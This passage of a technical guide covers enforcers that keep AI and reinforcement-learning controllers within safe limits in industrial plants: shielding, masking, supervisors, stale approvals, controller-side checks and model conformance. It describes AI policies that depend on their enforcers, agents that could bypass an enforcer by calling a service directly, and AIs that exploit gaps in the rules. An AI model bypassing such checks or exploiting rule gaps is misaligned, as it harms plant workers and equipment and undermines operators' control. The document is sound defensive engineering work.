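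In the drone task, the penalty worked best for both projection and replacement, and the policies trained with it scored higher on average than the unprotected ones. Recording the action that the enforcer actually sent helped projection but harmed replacement. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO, which assumes that its training data come from its own current policy. A replacement action is often very different from what that policy would have chosen. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the enforcer still had to replace 86% of the trained policy's actions when the training data contained the replacement action, compared with 10% when they contained the penalty.

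However, an AI that loses reward for every forbidden request may learn to stay far from the limits and leave much of the tank unused. The engineer should therefore check both how well the policy performs and how often the enforcer corrects it.

### Why the enforcer has to stay after training

A policy can look safe in every test with its enforcer and still be dangerous without it. If the training data record that a request for 9 led to a moderate inflow and no overflow, training gives the AI no reason to stop requesting 9. It has learned to control the tank and the enforcer together. If somebody then connects the policy directly to the valve, perhaps because it has never caused an incident, the valve will receive the request for 9.

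Masking creates the same dependence in a different way. The network never takes a forbidden action, so it never learns that the action is bad. Its preference for 9 can last throughout training without any visible effect.

The drone task shows how large this dependence can be. With the SAC algorithm, a trained policy still needed correction in 52% of its steps under projection, compared with 5% under random replacement. One PPO variant with random replacement and a penalty needed practically no corrections in its 30 test flights. That would not justify removing the enforcer, because 30 flights may not include a rare disturbance that would require a correction. Krasowski and colleagues point out that safety is guaranteed only while the check sits between the policy and the system it controls.

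Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, try to make a factory scheduler less dependent on its mask. They use two kinds of masking. The first overrides the probability of an impossible choice and handles outside constraints, such as a machine that has broken down. The second pushes the network away from impossible choices during training, so that it learns an approximation of the rules. Such a scheduler should need fewer corrections, but the enforcer still has to check each choice because the network learns the rules only approximately.

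### Masks in factory scheduling

Masks suit scheduling because at any moment most combinations of job and machine are impossible. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung model a workshop in which new jobs arrive in irregular bursts and machines fail more often as they wear out. A timed Petri net tracks the jobs and machines, and its conditions determine which choices the mask allows. They report that their scheduler consistently finished the work sooner than dispatching rules, simple rules for choosing the next job.

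*Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues, 2026) adds driverless vehicles that carry the parts and tools that several machines share, which makes the list of possible actions much longer. The scheduler also simulates a few steps ahead so it can send a vehicle to a machine before the part is ready. It matched conventional methods on small public benchmarks, and on larger problems it found shorter schedules in about a tenth of the computing time.

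These results, together with the gains over dispatching rules that He and colleagues measured, suggest that masked schedulers are competitive in simulation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of masking itself, because dispatching rules are a modest baseline and a gain over them reflects the learning method and the plant model as well as the mask.

An experiment that Lassoued, Lier and Schwung summarise gives a more direct comparison of ways to handle invalid actions. Penalties without a mask worked much worse as the number of actions grew, and they needed careful tuning. Removing invalid actions at selection, while leaving the network's learning rule unchanged, worked only when there were few actions. Setting the probabilities of invalid actions to zero in the network's output, as in the tank example, was reliable. These findings are consistent with the drone results, where penalties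 helped, because an enforcer also blocked the forbidden actions there.

### Language models that try again

When a language-model agent proposes a forbidden action, the system usually refuses it and lets the agent try again. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a year before *OperAItor*, tested how well this works for planning a recovery after a fault. The tests used random state machines with 4 to 25 states, and the model had to find a path from a faulty state to a normal one using only the listed transitions. One agent proposed a path, a second walked through it step by step, a validator identified the first illegal step, and another agent rewrote the prompt. The model had up to five new attempts. The abstract reports 180 state machines, although ten sizes with 20 machines each would make 200.

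Vyas and Mercangöz compared GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that ran locally. The table gives the share of valid paths for two of the larger sizes.

| Model | 12 states, first attempt | 12 states, after new attempts | 25 states, first attempt | 25 states, after new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
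| Llama 3.2 | 25% | 40% | 25% | 30% |

Retries helped the models that were already good but did little for Llama, the weak one. It often proposed a path the validator had already rejected, even though the new prompt told it to avoid earlier paths. On the largest machines, it used 3.6 retries on average and took 37 seconds. All three models are far behind current ones, so these failure rates are out of date. The pattern still matters for anyone who wants to run a small model inside a plant, because allowing five attempts helps little if the model repeats itself.

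Some of the perfect scores also deserve caution. On the smallest state machines, GPT-4o-mini found a valid path on the first attempt in 75% of cases and eventually in 100%, yet its average number of new attempts was zero. These three figures can't all be correct for the same 20 machines.

In the experiment, the software kept the last path after five failed attempts, even if that path was invalid, which would be unacceptable in a plant. The general design that Vyas and Mercangöz describe is better because it ends with a handover instead.

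Every step in a valid path is on the list of transitions, but the list may not describe a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they did not derive their state machines from plant data, alarms or interlocks. Even if it does, the plant may not follow the path, because a step might be an uncontrollable event that never happens, or a state might allow an uncontrollable event that leads to an accident. Supervisor synthesis covers the second case, but a check of individual transitions does not. The path may also take too long. For a known state machine, an ordinary search algorithm finds the shortest path almost instantly and without errors, so a language model would be useful only for what the state machine leaves out, such as working out from alarms and notes which state the plant is in.

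### A heater that would not wait

The second experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz shows the drawback of new attempts when the plant's state keeps changing. They used two small laboratory heaters, one of them constantly cooled by a fan. The model had to keep their average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power. One validator checked whether a proposal would bring the average closer to the target, and another checked whether the power was within its limits.

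On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, which adjusts the power according to the measured error. In simulation, the error was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for the PID controller. GPT-4o reached 0.82 in the simulation, and two Llama models had errors of about two degrees. GPT-3.5's simulated error was almost three times the PID controller's, although the abstract describes the language-model controller's performance as similar.

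The models made basic errors in physics. One gave both heaters the same power although one heater was already hotter. Another ignored heat losses. In one comparison, a model's forecast was 0.1 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30. A validator that relies on such forecasts will accept bad proposals and reject good ones.

A decision took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and up to 73 seconds. In the simulation, which paused while the model was working, it took 12 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference to the new attempts. While the model revised its proposal, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures no longer matched what the model expected, which led to further attempts. The tank allows one minute for everything, so an average of 34 seconds might just be acceptable, but a maximum of 73 would not. Vyas and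 Mercangöz conclude that PID control remains the best choice for loops with tight time limits and that language models suit supervisory or advisory work.

### Why a stricter enforcer can cause fewer refusals

Gu and Zhu use a small example to show why a stricter supervisor can refuse less often than the most permissive one. From a starting point, an agent can go directly to a goal or enter a room. In the room, it can leave for the goal or ask for a forbidden action. The room is safe, so the most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses only the forbidden action.

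Suppose the agent asks to enter the room half the time, and once inside it asks for the forbidden action 90% of the time. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent in and refuses only the forbidden action, so it refuses nine times per visit on average, or 4.5 times per run. A stricter supervisor never lets the agent in, and refuses once per run on average, at the start. If the probability of the forbidden request rises to 99%, the most permissive supervisor refuses about 50 times per run on average, while the stricter one still refuses once. In a plant, the room might be a cleaning mode in which an agent keeps asking to open a drain that has to stay shut.

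The difference matters even more if the agent has a limited number of calls. With six calls per run, the agent would run out before reaching the goal in about 30% of runs under the most permissive supervisor and in less than 2% under the stricter one. In a production system, the fallback would have to take over each time this happened.

Gu and Zhu turn this into a general rule. Let *J*(*x*) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the work from state *x*, let a refused request cost 1 and let an accepted one cost *c*, which is between 0 and 1. The refined supervisor starts from the most permissive one and keeps an action that leads from *x* to *x*′ only if

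*c* + *J*(*x*′) ≤ 1 + *J*(*x*).

The refined supervisor refuses a safe action if accepting it would lead to a higher total cost than refusing it. If every call has a cost of 1, finishing takes 10 calls on average from the room and 2 from the start, so the supervisor keeps the agent out of the room.

The same comparison determines when their release agent from the section on discrete decisions has to run its security scan before its tests. If the agent asks to deploy too early in 90% of its proposals between the tests and the scan, these requests add 4.4 refusals per run under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the refined one. At 98%, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2. If the agent is equally likely to ask too early after either check, a fixed order doesn't help, and both supervisors refuse equally often.

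To calculate *J*, the engineer needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A poor estimate leaves the system safe but can greatly increase the number of calls it needs. Gu and Zhu describe a case in which a poor estimate leads to a supervisor that needs 100 calls on average, while the most permissive one would need two.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Real agents may learn from a refusal, give up, or repeat themselves as Llama did. Gu and Zhu also assume that the agent can't see which actions the supervisor currently permits. Hiding this gives an attacker less information, but telling the agent that the maximum is 8 would usually save an attempt, which is probably more useful than secrecy for an ordinary process limit.

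Gu and Zhu's case is a software release, where nothing gets worse while the agent tries again, so each refusal does the same harm. In the tank, the level keeps rising and the permitted range shrinks, so the third refusal is more serious than the first. An engineer who wants to use the rule in a plant would have to add time to the states or penalize later refusals more heavily. Gu and Zhu tested their enforcer with a script that sometimes skipped ahead, not with a real language model. The script finished every task, with about 1.5 refusals of harmless requests per run, but it always continued with the next step after a refusal, which a language model may not do.

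### When a safe model makes a safe system

All five responses rely on the enforcer's model to identify forbidden proposals. Gu and Zhu list four assumptions under which a supervisor that is safe in the model also keeps the running system safe. They give an example of how each assumption can fail in a software release, and each example has a counterpart in the two-machine cell.

| Assumption | Failure in the software release | Failure in the two-machine cell |
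|---|---|---|
| The model starts in the system's real state | The model starts with an approval that nobody gave | After a restart, the model assumes an empty buffer, but two parts are in it |
| Each accepted action or outside event changes the model in the same way as the system | The software treats a command to delete the live database as a command to delete a test copy | The software records a start of machine 1 as a start of machine 2 |
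| Every state that the model allows is safe in reality | The forbidden states do not include a leaked password | The forbidden states include an overflow but not an open guard |
| Every action and every outside event passes through the enforcer | The agent calls the release service directly, or nobody reports an incident | A technician starts machine 1 from a laptop, or a worker puts a part into the buffer by hand |

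The model and the system match at the start, and every step keeps them matched. The supervisor never lets the model enter a forbidden state, so the system never enters an unsafe one. If any assumption fails, the proof no longer holds, however good the supervisor is.

According to Gu and Zhu, the software that translates requests into model actions is the most error-prone part in practice. The engineer can give the machine passwords only to the enforcer, so that an agent can't bypass it. Unreported events are harder to rule out, because a worker can still add a part by hand. The cell therefore needs a sensor that counts the parts in the buffer, and the enforcer has to read it before each decision.

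The enforcer can detect some of these failures itself, such as when machine 1 reports a finished part while the model has it idle. Gu and Zhu's enforcer then accepts no further actions and calls a person. This response is enough for a software release and usually for the cell, where the machines finish their parts and stop. In the tank, it would leave the valve open at its last setting, so the enforcer has to start closing the valve before it calls anyone.

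## Checking commands against the plant's current state

An enforcer that applies a correct rule to the wrong state reaches a wrong verdict. Sometimes the enforcer never receives the plant's state. More often, the state it uses was correct when the AI proposed the command, but the plant has changed by the time a machine carries it out.

### Judging a command without the machine's state

Suppose a machine has a light curtain, a sensor whose beams detect anyone reaching in, and its operator uses a chat window to request a speed of 100 RPM. The command is safe while the beams are clear but dangerous while someone's arm interrupts them. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) use this example in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* to explain what they call an answerability audit. Before they measure how well a model judges commands, they check whether its input contains enough information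 to determine the right answer.

A checker that reads only the text of a command can't tell whether the curtain is clear, so it receives the same input whether the command should be allowed or blocked. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong in one of the two cases. If it allows the command at random with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when it is not. On average it gets *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two cases right, whatever the value of *q*. A better model or a longer prompt can't change this unless the checker also receives the curtain's state.

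Taukoor and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, each combining a command with a machine state, for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Thirty of the cases form 15 pairs with the same command but states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, only one value differs. For example, the tank's inlet valve may open at a level of 50% but not at 96%. A model gets a pair right only if it allows the safe case and denies the unsafe one. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs each of four small open models got right.

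| Model | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The three successes without state were luck, because the models gave different answers to identical prompts.

Given only text, Mistral Small denied all 50 commands and was right 33 times, while Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and was right 17 times. Their accuracy differed only because the test contains more unsafe cases than safe ones. A buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked Mistral Small, which would stop production completely by denying every command.

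Adding the plant's current state helped three of the models. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states within each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, so these models were responding to the values. Llama still denied 94% of the cases when given the state.

An ordinary program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 pairs right. Taukoor and colleagues caution that the same rules had defined the expected answers, so the result shows that the inputs were sufficient, not that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

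The test has other limits. Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of it themselves, took only the filling station's rules from a real controller, and never executed a command. They describe the scores as specific to these models and this test. Larger current models may well do better when they receive the plant's current state, but the proof applies to any model that doesn't receive it.

Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful text, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3, another such filter, flagged 12 of them but also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

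An engineer can audit a bounding model the same way, by listing the variables in each rule and tracing each one to a sensor or controller. If the oven's enforcer gets no airflow reading, it can't apply the loading rule and has to refuse the command. Falsified readings need separate protection. Taukoor and colleagues gave their models complete and current values, so they did not test what happens when the values are old.

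### How an approved command becomes forbidden

In the two-machine cell, both machines are idle and the buffer contains one part. The AI proposes "start machine 1", and the enforcer approves it because the buffer has room for one more part. The command then waits for a shift leader to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator starts machine 1 by hand, and the finished part fills the buffer. When the shift leader confirms the command, machine 1 starts on a third part, which will not fit in the buffer.

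The rule and the state were both correct at the time of approval, but the command went stale while it waited. Basic supervisory control theory doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the plant and the supervisor change state together. *A theory of desynchronisable closed loop system* (2010) lists this assumption among the main obstacles to using synthesised supervisors in industry, where messages wait in buffers. *Overview of Networked Supervisory Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to assume that up to *D* uncontrollable events may happen between a decision and its effect, and to look for a supervisor that still works, though there may not be one. *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay* (2012) gives an example in which a nonblocking supervisor starts to block when a single event arrives late.

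Programmers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It also affects software agents, which may check a file or web page and then act after it has changed. Defences have had modest success so far. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining three defences reduced the share of flawed runs in a 66-task benchmark from 12% to 8%.

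Human confirmation adds waiting time, and the confirmation can become outdated before the software acts on it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved or under which version of the policy, so the software has to check the approval against the pending action immediately before acting. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state at the time and lets the software use it only once. If somebody approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment. In the cell, the shift leader would approve "start machine 1 while the buffer holds one part", and the approval would lapse when the buffer filled.

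*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this could happen, using a job shop's production log. If a scheduler decided at the moment a machine became idle, the machine left the idle state within a minute in 14% of cases and within an hour in 43%. For decisions at random times during idle periods, the figures were 0.13% and 5.4%. These rates come from one workshop, but they suggest that the timing of a plant's scheduling decisions matters as much as the speed of its software.

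### What a command has to carry

D'Agati and colleagues break the life of a command into separate moments:

1. **Decision.** The AI chooses an action on the basis of the state it has received.
2. **Validation.** The enforcer checks the command against its rules.
3. **Last check.** The enforcer, or a gateway behind it, checks the command once more.
4. **Release.** The gateway sends the command to the controller.
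5. **Effect.** The controller starts the action.

The plant can change between any two of these moments, so each command carries a contract that states how long the decision is valid and what it assumes. The table shows the contract's main fields, with values that would suit the cell.

| Field | Purpose | In the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Prevents a repeated message from causing a second start | A unique number |
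| Decision time | Starts the clock | 10:00:00 |
| Freshness window | Longest time from decision to validation | 5 seconds |
| Deadline | Longest time from decision to release | 10 minutes, to allow for the shift leader |
| Preconditions | What must be true of the plant | Machine 1 is idle, and the buffer holds fewer than two parts |
| Action and target | What to do, and to which machine | Start, machine 1 |

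Each precondition compares one value with one constant, so the software can work out from the text which values a command depends on. The enforcer refuses a command if a value is missing or has the wrong type, or if the enforcer can't reach its database. Because the AI and the enforcer may run on different computers, the enforcer shortens the deadline by the largest expected difference between their clocks.

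An AI can omit a precondition that a command needs. In one experiment, restart commands that did not include the line's state as a precondition were sent every time an operator had paused the line. This stopped when the operator's policy automatically added that precondition to every restart. In a system with a bounding model, that model should supply the mandatory preconditions, and the AI should only be able to add more.

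Stop commands need the opposite treatment, because refusing a stop may cause harm, while an outdated one is usually harmless. The enforcer in the study releases a supervisory stop without checking the state or its age, and cancels older commands for the same machine. Without this cancellation, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop that had arrived while they were on their way, compared with none when it was used. Emergency stops bypass the enforcer and go directly to the safety controller.

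### Why a check on a copy leaves a gap

An enforcer usually reads a copy of the plant's state from a database, and the copy is always slightly out of date. D'Agati and colleagues measured the consequences using a conveyor line. In their test, the AI submits a command to restart the conveyor, and an operator pauses the line up to 200 milliseconds later. The controller holds the authoritative state of the line and sends every change to the enforcer's database.

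The experiments ran on a single server, on the same server with separate containers and added network delays, and on reserved processor cores. They also used a long-distance connection, a local Wi-Fi network and two small embedded boards. Another test used OpenPLC, which turns an ordinary computer into a programmable logic controller.

A check on the copy blocked every change that had reached the copy in time, but let the others through. At least half of the pauses escaped the check when they came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission with the separate containers, 20 to 40 milliseconds after submission on the Wi-Fi network, and from 160 milliseconds up to the longest delay in the test on the long-distance connection.

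A faster check shortens the gap between the last check and the release but can't eliminate it. Even for changes that people or programs write directly to the database, the gap was still one to two milliseconds with the separate containers and about four on the embedded boards. D'Agati and colleagues also tried recording each approval in a single database operation that no other change could interrupt. They could then tell from the record exactly which changes came before and after each approval, but the gap was no shorter.

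The gap disappears only if the controller that holds the state makes the last check. In each scan, a controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs, which took place every 10 milliseconds in the experiment. If the check and the start of the action occur in the same scan, the controller's own state can't change between them. D'Agati and colleagues compared two versions of this check. An interlock tests whether the line is running now. A version-conditional command carries a version number for the line's state. The controller increases its own copy of the number whenever that state changes, and executes the command only if the two numbers match.

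| Last check | Restarts on a paused line | Restarts after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| Database copy only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The 567 restarts don't indicate how often this would happen in a plant, because the experimenters chose when to pause the line. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the design. They measured how wide the gap is and how weak the interlock is when a change has already reversed. On OpenPLC, about one in six commands without a check in the controller restarted a paused line, compared with none of 180 for either kind of controller check.

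A change that is undone before a command runs can still matter, depending on the rule. If a worker opens and closes a guard door while a restart is waiting, someone may now be inside, so the controller should reject the restart. In the cell, machine 2 may take a part out of the buffer after the hand-started part arrives, which makes room again. An interlock is then enough to prevent an overflow, but the plant makes one more part than the AI planned.

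The version number works only if the controller is the only component that changes the state and increases the number at every relevant change, and the database stores each value together with its version. The controller must also never reuse a number while an old command could still carry it. The OpenPLC program does not meet this last condition, because its counter restarts at zero after a reboot and runs out after about 327 seconds.

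Plants already have much of what an interlock needs. The OPC Foundation's *7.12.1 Start Method*, part of a communication standard for robots, includes a code that a system can return when it receives a start command but is not in the correct state. Instrumentation Tools' *#3 PLC Best Practices*, a guide for controller programmers, favours keeping logic in the controller because an operator's screen doesn't get enough updates to do calculations such as running totals well.

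No controller can close the gap for a value that another system owns. For example, a restart may also depend on the current order in the manufacturing execution system, and the controller has only a copy of that order. Protecting the two values together would require a transaction across both systems, which D'Agati and colleagues do not provide.

### Which changes should cancel a command

A version number protects against changes nobody noticed, but it can cancel good commands. How often this happens depends on what makes the number increase. D'Agati and colleagues compared three rules for when to increase it in the enforcer's database. In one test, unrelated updates arrived 100 times a second. In another, they replayed recorded sensor data from a hydraulic test rig, using a command that required a pressure to stay below a limit it never reached.

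| The version increases when | What cancels "start machine 1" | Good commands cancelled, unrelated updates | Good commands cancelled, pressure recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value changes or is rewritten | A temperature reading elsewhere in the cell | 64% | 37% |
| A value in the preconditions changes | The buffer going from no parts to one | 0% | 37% |
| A precondition becomes true or false | The buffer becoming full | 0% | 0% |

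If updates arrive at regular intervals, the expected share of cancelled commands is the number of relevant updates per second multiplied by the seconds between validation and the last check, up to 100%. With 100 relevant updates a second and a gap of 6 milliseconds, the expected share is 60%. A slower enforcer therefore loses more good commands, though an engineer can usually gain more by narrowing the version than by buying a faster computer. The better of this formula and a similar one for irregular updates came within seven percentage points of the results on most testbeds and within 13 on the embedded boards.

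The same choice arises inside the controller. When its version covered the line's state and three fast-changing variables, between 37% and 100% of valid commands never ran, depending on how quickly the variables changed. When the version covered only the line's state, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands.

Versions that track whether each precondition is true need more computing, because the database has to re-evaluate every precondition that an update touches. With 1,000 registered preconditions and 100 updates arriving per second, the original database layout processed only 53 updates per second. A better layout kept up, but with 10,000 preconditions it processed only about 11 per second. Such a backlog makes the copy older, which widens the gap. For a state such as "line paused", which changes a few times an hour, a version that tracks the values is simpler and works just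 as well.

The rest of the method needs little hardware. The enforcer validated 148 to 168 commands per second on one core of a small embedded board, at about 6 milliseconds each, and 909 to 956 per second on reserved server cores. An AI that dispatches jobs or restarts conveyors needs far fewer validations per second.

D'Agati and colleagues used software controllers without physical inputs or outputs, and ran most of their tests on real networks only once. The approach has not yet been tried with a wired controller in a plant. The argument for checking in the controller does not depend on the measured times, but those times could be quite different on a factory network.

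### Approvals that expire

A time limit is the simplest protection against stale commands, and remote-control systems have long offered one. ManualsLib's *IEC 60870-5-104*, a Siemens manual for the standard of that name, describes an option to check that a command's delay stays within a maximum. A time limit alone is weak because an operator can pause a line a millisecond after the decision, which makes even a recent command outdated. In tests by D'Agati and colleagues, an enforcer that checked only a command's age released every outdated restart command.

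Choosing the limit is also difficult. A long one lets stale commands through, while one shorter than the network delay blocks everything. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate a separate limit for each approval:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step.

In the paint shop, the oven needs an airflow of at least 2,000 cubic metres an hour. If the airflow is 2,300 and has recently been changing by about 20 each second, an approval to load a batch lasts 15 seconds. The method also sets a maximum duration, so an approval can't last for hours just because a reading has been steady.

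Shraga and colleagues tested this in five simulated software systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They checked each approved action again eight control steps later. Without expiry, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer valid; expiry reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, where they also measured performance, expiry left the average reward unchanged at −960. A fixed time limit reduced it to −1,200, which suggests that it rejected many actions that were still good.

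The calculation assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. If the fan's belt breaks, the airflow may drop below the limit in two seconds, and the approval would remain valid for another 13 seconds. Shraga and colleagues therefore call their method a heuristic, not a safety certificate. An engineer who knows the fastest possible rate of change can use that instead of the recent average. If the airflow can fall by at most 150 each second, a two-second approval is safe.

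Their experiment used an exact checker to give the approvals, so it did not test the method with a language model. In a separate test in the sensor network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals from four language models were invalid eight steps later, but these figures include approvals that were wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues also measure an approval's age from the sensor reading, not from the verdict, so if a model takes 30 seconds to respond, its approval is already 30 seconds old.

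Another option is to allow for the delay in advance. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute permitted actions that remain safe for the longest delay the engineer expects. In a driving simulator, their enforcer made a car brake earlier for pedestrians as the delay grew. Preparing the enforcer took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

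In the cell, this approach would let the enforcer approve "start machine 1" only when the buffer is empty. If one hand-started part then arrived before the command took effect, the buffer would still have room for the part the command produces. However, queued commands could use only half the buffer, and the guarantee would fail if the operator finished two parts in the meantime. The approach is reasonable for an old controller that nobody can reprogram.

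### Where to put the last check

The component that owns the state a rule depends on should run the last check, in the same step that starts the action. To apply this, the engineer identifies which component can change each value in the rule.

- **The controller that executes the command owns the value.** The check goes into that controller's scan. In the cell, one line of code that tests the two preconditions for starting machine 1 is enough. If a reversed change matters, the command also carries a version number that covers only the values in the rule.
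- **Another system owns the value.** The enforcer checks it as late as possible and sets a short deadline. Sometimes the engineer can move the value instead. For example, the controller could hold the "order active" flag, and the manufacturing execution system would have to ask the controller to change it.
- **The value is physical, such as a tank level.** No component owns it, because the level keeps changing whatever the software does. The controller reads the sensor in the same scan, and the limit needs a margin for the change that can occur between readings.

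The earlier check in the enforcer is still useful because it can run a large supervisor or simulation that would not fit in a small controller, and it can give the AI a reason for a refusal. But it can't be the last check for a state that the controller owns. D'Agati and colleagues consider the extra effort worthwhile mainly for commands that could cause serious harm or that wait a long time.

Logs from normal operation can reveal a check in the wrong place or with the wrong settings:

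| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A machine starts a fraction of a second after someone paused it | The last check reads a copy |
| The controller often refuses commands that the enforcer has just approved | The last check works, but the enforcer's copy is too old |
| Refusals increase when sensors report more often, although all values stay within limits | The version number covers too many values |
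| Refusals increase when the network is slow | The time limit is shorter than the normal delay |
| The log lists commands as executed, but the machine did nothing | The software records an approval or a release as an effect |

Some plants will show none of these signs because operators rarely intervene at the wrong moment. Before the AI takes control, the engineer can repeat the pause experiment with the machine's drive disconnected, each time sending a start command and pausing the line 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds later. If the controller's output ever switches on while the line is paused, the last check is in the wrong place.

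## Testing the model against the plant

Every guarantee described so far requires the bounding model to be conformant, meaning that its predicted behaviours include everything relevant that the real plant can do. The model doesn't have to be exact. If the tank's level turns out to be 84 percent, a prediction of "between 78 and 88" is conformant, but "exactly 85" is not.

A bounding model can be unsafe because a parameter, such as the flow through a valve, is wrong, or because an event, such as a worker adding a part by hand, is missing. It can also predict the plant's behavior correctly and still permit something harmful because nobody wrote a rule against it. Comparing the model with plant data can reveal wrong parameters and some missing events, but not a missing rule, because the plant still behaves as predicted.

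### A valve that delivers too much

The tank's permitted maximum of 8 at a level of 80 percent was set on the assumption that the valve is accurate. Suppose the valve delivers 10 percent more than the commanded flow, and nothing flows out.

| Minute | Commanded inflow | Delivered inflow | Level with an accurate valve | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.8 | 88 | 88.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 93 | 94.3 |
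| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 95 | 96.5 |

Rechecking every minute does not prevent this. After the first minute, the enforcer reads 88.8 and calculates that the level will exceed 95 even if the valve closes as fast as possible. The fallback then closes the valve at that rate, but the original plan did the same, so the level still reaches 96.5.

The engineer therefore has to allow for the error before the first command. With a possible excess of 10%, the condition becomes

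1.1 × (*u* + (*u* − 3) + (*u* − 6)) ≤ 15,

which lowers the permitted maximum from 8 to about 7.5.

Lower commands tolerate much larger errors. A command of 8 tolerates no excess, but 7 tolerates 25% and 6 tolerates 67%. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses margins like these, which depend on both the state and the command. An engineer can use them to decide where accurate measurements are worth the effort. In this tank, the valve's accuracy matters only near the upper end of the permitted range.

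### An event that the model leaves out

Suppose both machines in the two-machine cell are working and one part is in the buffer. Machine 1 and the buffer together hold two parts, which the supervisor allows. A worker then puts a reworked part into the buffer by hand. If machine 1 finishes before machine 2 can take another part, the buffer has only two places for three parts, even though the enforcer permitted every command.

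The part-counting sensor recommended earlier would detect the extra part, but by then machine 1 is already running. Modeling the worker's adding a part as an uncontrollable event doesn't solve the problem either, because if the worker may fill any free place at any time, the synthesis never lets machine 1 start. The engineer has to change the cell. A separate tray for reworked parts would remove the event. A hatch that unlocks only when the sum is below two, and blocks machine 1 while open, would make the event controllable.

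Software can also go wrong by assuming that a command has taken effect. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a control program, written by a language model, that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If gripping takes longer than the wait, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands come in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper holds anything. A bounding model that allowed "raise lift" after "close gripper" would permit the same error. To prevent it, the model needs a state "workpiece held" that only a sensor reading can set.

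PLCWorld has 100 simulated tasks, each with several operating conditions, for a total of 473 cases. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. A preliminary check tested whether each program had the required structure and used its inputs and outputs correctly. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed, 37% still ended in a failed task, a broken safety rule or both. Doubling the final deadline changed the success rates of the six tested models by at most 1.3 percentage points, so slowness was rarely the cause. These programs controlled the plant directly, with no enforcer, and newer models may write better programs. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how a bounded AI would perform, but they are a good reason not to rely on checks that ignore the plant.

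Formal verification can also miss such errors. Kim and colleagues adapted Agents4PLC, a system whose language-model agents write a program and then verify it. The adapted system produced verified programs for 11 tasks, and these succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule, though the tasks may have been easier than average. One verified program failed in all of its cases. It had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, where a sensor confirmed its arrival. The program treated this signal as permission to release the workpiece, so the gripper waited for an arrival that could not happen until it opened. The verified properties contained the same misreading, and the verification used no model of the plant. Tests of a bounding model should therefore start from the sensor's documentation and the machine itself, not from the model's description of the signal.

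PLCWorld's simulator has a similar weakness, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because they have not compared its plant responses with physical equipment.

### Permitted actions that still do harm

An AI that optimises one measure will use any freedom the rules leave, including options no operator would choose. The table gives four hypothetical examples.

| Harm | What the AI does within the rules | Missing requirement |
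|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Leaves painted parts in a dusty hall for three hours, because the oven rule only sets a minimum of ten minutes | A maximum waiting time |
| Worn equipment | Switches the tank's inflow between 4 and 7 every minute | A limit on valve movement per hour |
| A starved line | Never starts machine 1, so machine 2 runs out of parts | A deadline for the next start |
| An exploited gap | Restarts one of three furnaces every 20 minutes, because each furnace may restart once an hour | A limit for all the furnaces together |

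An enforcer that can only block actions can't enforce the deadline for machine 1. It needs a fallback dispatcher that starts the machine when the AI does not.

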